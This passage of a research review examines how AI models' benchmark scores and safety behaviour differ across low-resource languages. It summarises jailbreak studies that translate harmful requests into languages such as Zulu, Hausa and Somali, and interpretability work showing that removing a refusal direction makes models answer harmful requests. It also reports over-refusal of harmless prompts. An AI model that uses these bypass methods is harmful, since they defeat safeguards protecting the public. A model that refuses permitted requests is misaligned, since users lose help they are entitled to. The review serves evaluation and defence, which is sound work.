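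Comparisons within one card are more reliable. In the May card, the gap for Opus 4.8 was 1.7 points smaller than for Opus 4.7. Its low-resource average was 1.2 points higher, and the other half point came from a lower English score. A drop in English accounts for more of the change in the figure that Anthropic highlights, the average gap over all languages. This gap fell from 3.9 points for Opus 4.6 to 2.6 for Opus 4.8, but the English score fell by a full point and the overall average rose by only 0.3.

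The exam is also close to its ceiling in English. All the English scores in the table are between 91.8% and 94.4%, and some MMLU questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so there is little left to gain. A gap can shrink near a ceiling even if a language is as much of a handicap as before. Suppose that asking in Hausa always divides a model's odds of a right answer by 2.7. A model that scores 60% in English would get about 36% in Hausa, a gap of 24 points, while one that scores 94% in English would get about 85%, a gap of 9 points.

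Comparing odds instead of points largely avoids this problem. The odds of a right answer were about 11 times as high in English as in Hausa for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about twice as high for GPT-5.4. The two tests differ, but a ceiling can't explain a change that large, so most of the improvement since GPT-3.5 is probably real. The recent changes are much smaller. The odds in English were 2.0 times those in the low-resource languages for Gemini 3 Pro, and 1.8 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

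*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same questions in 29 languages and is a harder exam, which leaves more room for differences between languages to show.

Models may also have seen the questions during training. MMLU has been on the web since 2020 and Global MMLU since 2024, while the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 extends to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The gap will look too wide if a model has memorised only the English questions, and too narrow if it has also memorised the translations. Readers can't tell from the cards' scores which has happened. New questions would be a better test if evaluators also wrote them in English. *AfriSUD* came out after the models it tested, but it has no matching English score, so it can't show whether the gap has changed.

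The size of the gap also depends on which languages are included. Opus 4.8's average gap is 2.6 points over all 41 languages other than English, but 7.7 points over the five in which it did worst: Igbo, Yoruba, Chichewa, Somali and Malagasy. If a developer reported only Nepali and Sinhala as its low-resource languages, the gap would be 2.3 points.

More recent Claude cards give only averages. Anthropic reported 93.2% on Global MMLU for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and 94.0% for Fable 5.1 in September. These are higher than any average in the two earlier cards, but we can learn little from them about low-resource languages, which make up only 12 of the 42 languages. If Fable 5.1 averaged 95% in the other 30, it must have averaged 91.5% in the low-resource ones, and if it averaged 96% in the others, it must have averaged 89%. A ten-point drop in Igbo alone would lower the overall average by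 about a quarter of a point.

Even a full table of scores covers only the languages into which someone has translated the exam. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o mini scored 37.4% in Northern Sotho, lower than in Hausa or Amharic. Global MMLU includes neither Northern Sotho nor Wolof, so a model could fail completely in both without lowering its average.

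## How refusal and red-team results change across languages

Tests of newer models give mixed results on whether safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages. Some models refuse less often in these languages, some refuse more often, and small models often write text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. People still claim that safeguards are generally weaker in these languages, citing a 2023 result in which translating a harmful request into Zulu was often enough to get an answer from the best model then available.

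### Four outcomes behind one number

A model that receives a harmful request can refuse it, give a harmful answer, give an answer that is on topic but useless, or misunderstand the request. An attack success rate should count only the harmful answers, but many tests count every response that isn't a refusal. This miscounting matters less in English, because models nearly always understand the request. In a language that a model handles poorly, useless answers and misunderstandings can outnumber refusals and harmful answers combined.

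Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score that separates willingness from ability:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the grades for how specific and how convincing an answer is run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 overall, and so does a willing answer that is neither specific nor convincing. In a comparison of several automatic graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a grader that only searched for refusal phrases overstated the harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model judge using this formula was off by 0.01.

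### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English collection, into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and sorted them into three groups. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
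|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |

GPT-4 refused least often in Hmong, but two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. It often just named the language or translated the request into English. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have given success rates of 95% for Hmong and 83% for Zulu, wrongly making Hmong look like the most dangerous language.

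The best-known figure from the paper, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered harmfully in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). That is a reasonable measure of what a determined attacker could do by trying several languages. It overstates how often a speaker of only one of them would get a harmful answer, since the average over the four languages was 35%. The English rate is also based on one attempt per request rather than four, and extra attempts raise the rate by themselves. Combining four mid-resource languages in the same way gave 22%, although none of them was above 13.3% alone.

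Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found the outputs "generally vacuous or incoherent". The 2023 paper had illustrated its attack with the opening of a reply that seemed to give instructions for a weapon, but the full replies Souly and colleagues obtained had no usable information. They did not count these outputs, so their replication gives no corrected rate to replace the 43%.

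The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Yong and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, which a vague reply can do. They also noticed that the translated replies were less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak, though they found many of the translations coherent and harmful. The 43% figure is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's safeguards often failed in Scots Gaelic, but it probably overestimates how often the reply would have helped a criminal.

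Souly and colleagues also tested whether attacks make models less competent. They applied 37 attack methods to requests sent to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so a worse answer after an attack must come from reduced ability. The methods that most often got past other models' refusals tended to worsen Dolphin's answers and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 ordinary exam questions.

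This loss of competence gave some accidental protection in 2023, but the protection lasts only while models are weak in the language. Frontier models now answer exam questions in Hausa about as well as older ones did in English, so GPT-4's vague answers don't show that its successors' answers will also be vague.

Two other studies from 2023 also found that models gave more unsafe answers in low-resource languages. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine languages to build the MultiJail benchmark. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the requests in English and to an average of 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0.63% and 14.9%.

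These rates look much lower than the Zulu result, but the two studies nearly agree on Bengali, which both tested. The same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the AdvBench requests in Bengali and 12.7% of the MultiJail requests. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from the choice of languages. One study counts Bengali as low-resource, while the other puts it in the middle group.

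Deng and colleagues also added an English jailbreak instruction to each request. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28% in English and 41% on average in the other languages, and the amount of text in a language made much less difference. For an attacker who could pick whichever language worked, the rate was 79.05%. Its closeness to the 79% from AdvBench is a coincidence.

XSafety, the benchmark from *All Languages Matter*, has 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages. The clearest division in ChatGPT's results was between English, where 1.0% of responses were unsafe, and the other nine languages, where the average was 15.9%. The rate was 37.4% in Bengali, but it was also higher in Japanese (21.0%) than in Hindi (18.3%), and higher in French than in Arabic.

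### Small models in Somali

*SomaliBench Eval* (May 2026) provides the clearest recent example of rates of refusal and harmful answers changing independently. It tested four open models that can run on an ordinary computer, using the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the replies, and the author, a native Somali speaker, labelled the 34 that it declined to grade.

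| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful in English | Harmful in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

Judged by refusals alone, Aya lost nearly all its safeguards in Somali. Yet it gave 17 harmful answers in English and only four in Somali, because 91 of its Somali replies made no sense, were off topic or were in another language. (Somali isn't one of the 23 languages that Aya's developer lists as supported.)

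Even the replies labelled harmful were mostly poor. Of the 30 in Somali, only nine were coherent passages in that language, and all nine came from Gemma, which also refused most often in Somali. Gemma gave helpful replies to 32% of 50 harmless Somali requests. The other three models managed 2% or less, so their low refusal rates are weak evidence of what a more fluent model would do.

### Larger models in Hausa and other languages

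*LSR* (March 2026) reports the steepest drop in refusals among larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. These rates are imprecise because the study used few requests, and two features of its design probably exaggerate the drop.

The English requests are blunt, while the versions in the other languages place the same intent in a local cultural setting, so language and framing change together. The paper argues that language matters more, but it gives no refusal rate for English requests with the same framing. The program that counts refusals also searches for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would count a Hausa refusal of more than 20 words from Gemini as a harmful answer. The paper documents a harmful reply in each of the four languages, so some failures were real, but the size of the drop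 in refusals is very uncertain.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested three stronger models with 60 requests about harms in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and election interference. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. Each request had four wordings, so each model gave 240 answers per language. The table shows the percentage of answers that a model judge rated safe.

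| Model | English | Hausa | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 30.8 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4 | 27.9 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1 | 44.6 | −7.5 |

Claude did better in Hausa than in English. The paper's abstract gives its rates as 45.0% and 36.7%, a difference of one answer in each language. If the answers are independent, each gap has a margin of error of about nine points, so GPT-5.1's drop is probably real, but Claude's improvement could be chance.

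A paired analysis could give narrower margins, but the paper's counts of changed answers are inconsistent with its rates. GPT-5.1 went from 109 safe answers in English to 74 in Hausa, so at least 35 answers must have become unsafe, but the paper reports 18.

Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more often when it is unsure of the language. They didn't include harmless requests, so we can't tell whether Claude was better at recognising harm in Hausa or just refused more requests overall. All three models also failed on more than half of the English requests, perhaps partly because the test covers matters such as cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters, which developers may treat as less serious than violence.

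In the largest comparison, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the MultiJail requests to models from five companies. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular randomness setting, and collected ten answers to every request in every language. GPT models often had their highest unsafe rate in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the 2023 studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest rate in English. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

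Grok's Bengali results don't seem to come from misunderstanding the requests. Zhang and colleagues had a second model look for replies that showed incomprehension. It flagged only 2.2% of replies, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. Some configurations also did worst in English on XSafety, though not all the same ones.

The pattern is less widespread than the count of 22 configurations suggests. Sixteen were versions of Grok, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude, and most models appear several times with different settings. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so its differences between languages are probably small. The finding is strong evidence against a universal rule, but most of the evidence comes from one developer's models.

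Similar averages can also hide failures on particular requests. Zhang and colleagues estimated how hard each request should be in each language, given its difficulty in English and the language's overall effect on difficulty. They found that 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than expected, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, models were also more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. A test that collects one answer per request will therefore be less repeatable in Swahili than in English.

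MultiJail has faults that matter more now that most models' unsafe rates are low. Native speakers found notable or more serious problems in 11% of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. A model judge rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refuses to help is counted as safe.

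### Refusing harmless requests

A model can raise its safety score in Hausa by refusing more requests of every kind, which would make it less useful but no better at recognising harm. Evaluators have to include harmless requests to detect this.

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. They wrote 500 prompts in English, including 125 harmless ones, and had native speakers translate them. GPT-4o graded the answers. Most harmless prompts got a safe answer and between 4% and 9% got a refusal, but some small models did far worse. Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts (61.6%) in Punjabi.

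In the benchmark's most prominent result, answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe this as a different safety judgment in nearly 90% of cases. A single different label out of 12 counts as disagreement, so the rate can be this low even if models usually behave alike in any two languages. For example, if each language independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match for only about one prompt in eight. On another measure of consistency, the models scored between 58% and 85%.

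The labels also make the disagreement look worse. The categories were safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, but the definition of a safe answer includes a clear and appropriate refusal. GPT-4o could therefore label the same polite refusal "safe" in Hindi and "refusal" in Odia. The share of unsafe answers is easier to interpret, and across the ten models it ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to 50% for Qwen 1.5, an older small model. Newer Grok models had the highest rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, so a developer's ranking on one safety test may not hold on another.

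Over-refusal doesn't affect every model. In Al Sahili and colleagues' tests, it was the main problem outside English for Qwen but not for Llama. In Somali, Aya refused 34% of harmless requests and Llama refused none, though Llama's replies were hardly ever helpful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that in languages with fewer resources, models still answered harmless requests but refused harmful ones less often, which means their safeguards were failing.

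Over-refusal of ordinary medical questions seems to be rare and may be disappearing. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, GPT-4o declined 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili (about six of 400), 2.0% in Zulu (about eight of 400) and none in English. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash never declined.

### When safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages

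The old rule fits best when a model reliably refuses harmful requests in English and can write a usable answer in another language, but its safety training doesn't carry over to that language. GPT-4 in Zulu was probably such a case, and GPT-5.1 in Hausa may be one now. Gemma shows the same pattern on a small scale, with no harmful answers in English and ten in Somali.

When a model barely knows a language, it stops refusing harmful requests, but most of its answers are useless to an attacker. Those answers may become useful when a new version knows the language better, and an evaluator who records only the attack success rate will get no warning of that change.

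The rule can also fail because a model is permissive in English. Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers to only a quarter of the English requests in the Hausa test, so its Hausa results could not be much worse. A gap near zero between languages therefore doesn't show that a model has good safeguards. For someone choosing an assistant, the rate of harmful answers in the language they will use matters more than the gap.

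Well-resourced languages can have weak spots too. In the safety institutes' joint test, jailbreaks of one model worked far more often in Japanese than in English. Some newer models are much more consistent, at least in well-resourced languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of harmful requests into Spanish or Chinese and found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in every version. This result doesn't establish that the model would be as consistent in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

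### What developers report

Developers could answer many of these questions, since they can test their models on a large scale before release, but the safety results they publish are often too general to help. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports multilingual safety only as a 0.11% change from Gemini 3 Pro. It gives neither the underlying rate nor separate results by language, so a reader can't tell how either model behaves in Swahili. Anthropic's summary of its safety tests for Claude Opus 5 describes high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and little over-refusal, but it doesn't separate the results by language either.

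OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that classify content according to a written policy. Its multilingual results are scores on exam questions translated into 14 languages. OpenAI notes that these scores do not directly measure how well the models classify content. A model could understand Swahili well enough to score highly and still fail to recognise a threat written in it.

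On 7 July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. It covers the most severe misuse, involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm and method of testing, along with how much the graders disagreed. It also recommends validating model judges in each language before relying on them.

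The brief advises evaluators to test the model and the finished product separately, because a product may have filters that screen requests and answers. It is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both, and the answer affects what a developer should fix. Most of the studies above are also limited evidence about finished products, because a filter might block an answer that the model alone would give.

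For severe risks, the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, instead of just counting refusals. That requires a baseline in the same language, such as what someone could find by searching the web in Hausa. This approach would address empty jailbreaks, since a vague reply adds nothing. But it needs people who know both the language and the weapons or cyber field, and few do. English-only tests can also miss a model's abilities, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages.

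The brief treats language and culture as separate sources of failure. A model may recognise a threat in fluent Hausa but miss one that depends on a local institution or idiom. Translated English requests mostly test for language failures, so the brief favours material by native authors. It cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, but doesn't mention their finding that some models do worst in English.

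No developer can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the brief suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. It calls for wider coverage when testing for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose any language. That wider coverage doesn't extend to ordinary use, where many people would depend on the minimum standard, and the brief doesn't specify what that standard should include.

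## Why safeguards learned in English may not work in other languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Hausa may have failed to detect the harm in Hausa, or may have detected it and answered anyway. These failures can produce the same answer but need different fixes, so some researchers look for the cause inside the model. Nearly all of this work uses small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internal states of models such as Claude or GPT.

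### How to compute a refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 32. After each layer, every token has an internal state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the state at the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average state on harmful prompts − average state on harmless prompts

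The result is another list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, or direction, from the harmless average to the harmful one. Researchers often compute a direction for every layer and keep the one that affects refusals most. They measure this effect by either removing the part of each state that lies along the direction or pushing the states further along it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing the direction makes chat models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

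The name is slightly misleading because the calculation needs only prompts, so it produces an arrow even in a language in which the model never refuses. The arrow reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts, including topic and style, so the sets should differ in little except harm.

### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA (August 2026), extends Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected Google's translations to make a literal version of each prompt, then rewrote it to match local usage. Some changes were small, as in a Swahili pair about a fake bank account where only the word for "fake" differs.

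The main measurements come from layer 16 of three models from 2024, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each language, Oppong and colleagues computed an arrow from harmless to harmful prompts and compared it with the English one:

share retained = (English arrow · other arrow) / (English arrow · English arrow)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The share is 100% if the other arrow extends as far in the English direction as the English arrow does, and 0% if the two arrows are at right angles. A negative share means harmful prompts lie further towards the English harmless side than harmless prompts do.

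For literal Swahili prompts in Llama, the share is 4.73 / 17.32, or 27%. For literal Hausa prompts in Qwen2.5, it is 3.03 / 311.94, or about 1%. The division corrects for the much larger numbers in Qwen's internal states. The share depends on both the arrow's length and its angle to the English arrow. Llama's Swahili arrow is about 59% as long as its English one, and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, is 0.46. Multiplying the two gives 27%. Qwen's Hausa arrow is about 30% as long as its English one and almost at right angles to it.

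The table gives the share retained, as a percentage, for literal and then localised prompts.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

The share was above 10% only for Swahili in Llama, and half of the shares for the literal prompts were negative. Localising the prompts changed the share by at most about three percentage points. The literal and localised arrows were nearly parallel, with similarities of 0.95 or more. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode both versions alike, but both arrows start from the same harmless average, so they would probably be similar anyway.

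The study's biggest weakness is that its harmless prompts came from different sources in different languages. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Hausa and Swahili ones from a general instruction set, and the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences. The Twi arrow may therefore partly measure the difference between a question and an ordinary sentence. Such mismatches could make the shares too low, but they don't easily explain why Llama retained so much more in Swahili than in Hausa.

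Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would give a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". It averaged about 1%. This doesn't mean that 99% of the requests would get harmful answers, because a model can refuse in many other words. There is also no matching figure for English to compare it with. The probability was 3.6% for literal prompts in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. Yet Hausa retained almost none of the English direction, so the share retained is a poor guide to which languages get the most refusals.

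The paper concludes that models understand the requests but don't connect them to refusal. In its main example, Mistral agrees in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. However, the note beside that example says Mistral failed to understand the literal prompt and had only a limited understanding of the localised one. Qwen replied to some Twi prompts in French, saying they seemed to be in Wolof. Such failures look more like poor language ability than a safeguard that didn't switch on.

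### A direction that works in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and tested models from four families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They call a language "safety-aligned" if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Removing the English direction greatly reduced refusals in all of these languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

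Yoruba was the exception. Even without any intervention, the models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. Compliance here means any reply that WildGuard did not class as a refusal, so it can include nonsense. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in their internal representations outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse. Their own measure of separation does not fit this explanation well. In Llama, separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), but the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

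One low-resource language is too few to support a general claim, so in October 2026 Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*). The table combines results from both studies and shows the percentage of harmful requests a model complied with, first normally and then with the English direction removed or added.

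| Language | Model | Normal | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Gemma 2 9B | 57 | 87 | 28 |
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5 14B | 88 | 98 | 41 |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5 14B | 92 | 99 | 43 |

The English direction affected all four languages, but adding it nearly eliminated compliance only in Belarusian. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did not work reliably in any language. Removing the Bashkir direction raised English compliance only from 5% to 6%. This may be because the model seldom refuses in Bashkir, which leaves little refusal to detect when comparing Bashkir prompts. Ivanova tested only one model and checked the machine translations through related languages, without native proficiency in any of the three non-English languages.

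### Do the two findings conflict?

Much of the conflict between the two studies arises because they measured different things. Oppong and colleagues measured how far harmful prompts in another language move the model along the English direction, while Wang and colleagues moved the model along that direction themselves and measured the effect. In Ivanova's test, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to the English one, yet adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir. The English direction can therefore still work in another language even when the retained share is near zero.

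Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. The choice of languages explains some of it. Wang and colleagues claim universality only for languages in which models already refuse reliably, and warn that it may not extend to languages with extremely little data. The choice of prompts matters too. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that a model was unlikely to refuse, while Oppong and colleagues describe no such step. The choice of layer may also matter. Ivanova made the main comparison at layer 30, but Bashkir's similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40, so measuring at a single layer can miss a signal.

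*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026) tested the same two models in 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic, and its results conflict with those of Oppong and colleagues. It computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far the model's internal state lay along that direction. In most languages, a random harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, and the figure was far above 50% even in the worst cases. Oppong and colleagues instead found negative shares for Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Qwen, which would mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average. The two studies didn't use identical layers and directions, but the most likely cause of the conflict is the mismatched harmless prompts in LoDNA. The June study used translations of the same prompts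 in every language, so its result is more reliable.

### Does the direction cause refusals?

The LoDNA measurements are only correlations, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments that add or remove a direction give stronger evidence, because refusals change when researchers change the internal state and nothing else. They show that the direction can influence refusals, but not that a weak signal is why a model answers an ordinary harmful request in Hausa, because an intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same interventions to test whether a direction is relevant, without claiming that they establish causal mediation.

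An intervention can also produce refusals unrelated to harm. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) added the English refusal direction while models processed requests in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Igala. At the highest strength tested, Qwen2.5 7B refused 55% of harmful Hausa requests, up from 4%, but it also refused 50% of harmless ones. In the small models, most of the supposed refusals that Faruna checked by hand were only statements that the model was unsure of the language. In Llama 3.1 70B, 92% of the checked Yoruba refusals were judged genuine. The study needs independent replication because some of its figures don't add up. For example, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate in Swahili starts at 46% and rises by 62 points, which would put it above 100%.

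The June 2026 study comes closer to explaining ordinary failures. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on the shared direction than those in high-resource languages, and needed a larger push along it before refusals peaked. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal states, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They added the direction when the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful and removed it otherwise. In Swahili, the share of harmful requests that Llama refused rose from 39% to 54%, while the share of harmless ones it refused stayed below 2%.

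No single explanation fits the remaining failures in every model. In Gemma 2 9B, 94% of them were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. In Qwen2.5 7B, 68% were prompts that the classifier had flagged but the model answered despite the added push. A better threshold would therefore fix most of Gemma's failures but not most of Qwen's.

### Evidence from training

If weak safeguards come from too little safety training in a language, that training should leave a measurable trace. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured one such trace by giving a model a harmful request with a safe and an unsafe answer already written:

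reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, the reward gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The gap is on a logarithmic scale, so these values mean that the model gave tokens in the safe answer about 4.9 times as much probability as those in the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as much in Swahili, where it had almost no preference for the safe answer. The table compares reward gaps with attack success rates on 100 requests, which are the percentages after the slash.

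| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58 / 9 | 0.36 / 22 | 0.60 / 15 | 0.04 / 55 | 0.05 / 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.32 / 0 | 0.69 / 9 | 0.76 / 4 | 0.42 / 24 | 0.41 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.87 / 13 | 1.81 / 9 | 0.78 / 20 | 0.14 / 69 | 0.20 / 98 |

Attacks generally succeed more often where the gap is smaller. However, the answers were machine-translated, and awkward Swahili could blur the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

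Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on 100 translated examples per language to bring the gap in each language closer to the gap in English. On MultiJail, this cut Llama's attack success rate in Swahili from 38% to 11%, while training on the same examples with DPO, a standard method, cut it only to 37%. The English safeguards were therefore a useful target, but the model still needed examples in Swahili. Any reply other than a meaningful refusal counted as a successful attack, so some of the improvement may come from irrelevant replies becoming refusals.

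In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the model that several languages share. They identified neurons (single values within a layer) that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then traced the pathways linking them from one layer to the next. To test these pathways, they disabled them by replacing the neurons' values with their averages on harmless requests. Disabling the pathways that other languages share with English raised Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate in those languages from 31% to 53%, while disabling a random set of the same size made almost no difference. In Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, the rate rose from 33% to 92%.

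This is good evidence that some refusal mechanisms work across several languages, and training results support it. When Miao and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on safety examples but left out one language at a time, the average attack success rate in the omitted languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. The choice of pathways to train matters more in some models than in others. Training only the selected pathways lowered Llama's average rate from 32% to 5%, but training random ones lowered it to 9%, so most of the drop came from the safety examples. In Qwen3 8B, training random pathways barely helped.

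Developers can also put a separate filter in front of an assistant. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built one with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run offline on many devices. They translated a set of prompts into 100 languages, averaged a language model's internal representations of the prompts in each language, and used these averages to group the languages into eight clusters. They trained the filter on 13 languages, with at least one from each cluster, and report that it also works in languages it wasn't trained on. Some tests include naturally collected text, but their scores combine all the available languages. The six main benchmarks cover Hausa, but their non-English versions are machine-translated, so the results don't show how well the filter handles harmful Hausa as people write it. A successful filter also doesn't show that the assistant behind it has learned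 to refuse harmful requests.

Teaching a model a new language can weaken its safeguards even if the training text is harmless. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) reports this for Newari, a language of Nepal. The new language may not be the whole cause, because training on ordinary mathematics problems also weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to *RefusalGuard* (2026). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes similar losses in older models after training on mathematics, code or film reviews. Anyone who adapts an open model to Hausa should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards in both English and Hausa.

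### What internal measurements can add

Internal measurements are most useful where nobody can grade enough answers. Oppong and colleagues chose them partly because model judges are unreliable in languages such as Twi. An evaluator needs only labelled prompts to check whether a model internally separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the check works even if every reply is garbled. A model that separates them well but rarely refuses harmful prompts might need only a small adjustment, while one that separates them poorly probably needs more training in the language. Evaluators could also use the results to decide which languages most urgently need human graders.

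These measurements still require people who know the language to check that the harmful and harmless prompts differ only in harm, and measuring a reward gap requires well-written answers as well. Evaluators also need access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial assistants unless the developer does the work or grants access. The share of the English direction retained did not track refusals even within LoDNA, so it can't be reliably converted into a refusal rate without checking it against graded answers.

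These methods do not apply to most medical questions. When a parent asks in Hausa how much malaria medicine to give a child, the request is harmless and a model should answer it, but the refusal direction carries no information about whether the dose in the answer is right.

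## Medical benchmarks in several languages

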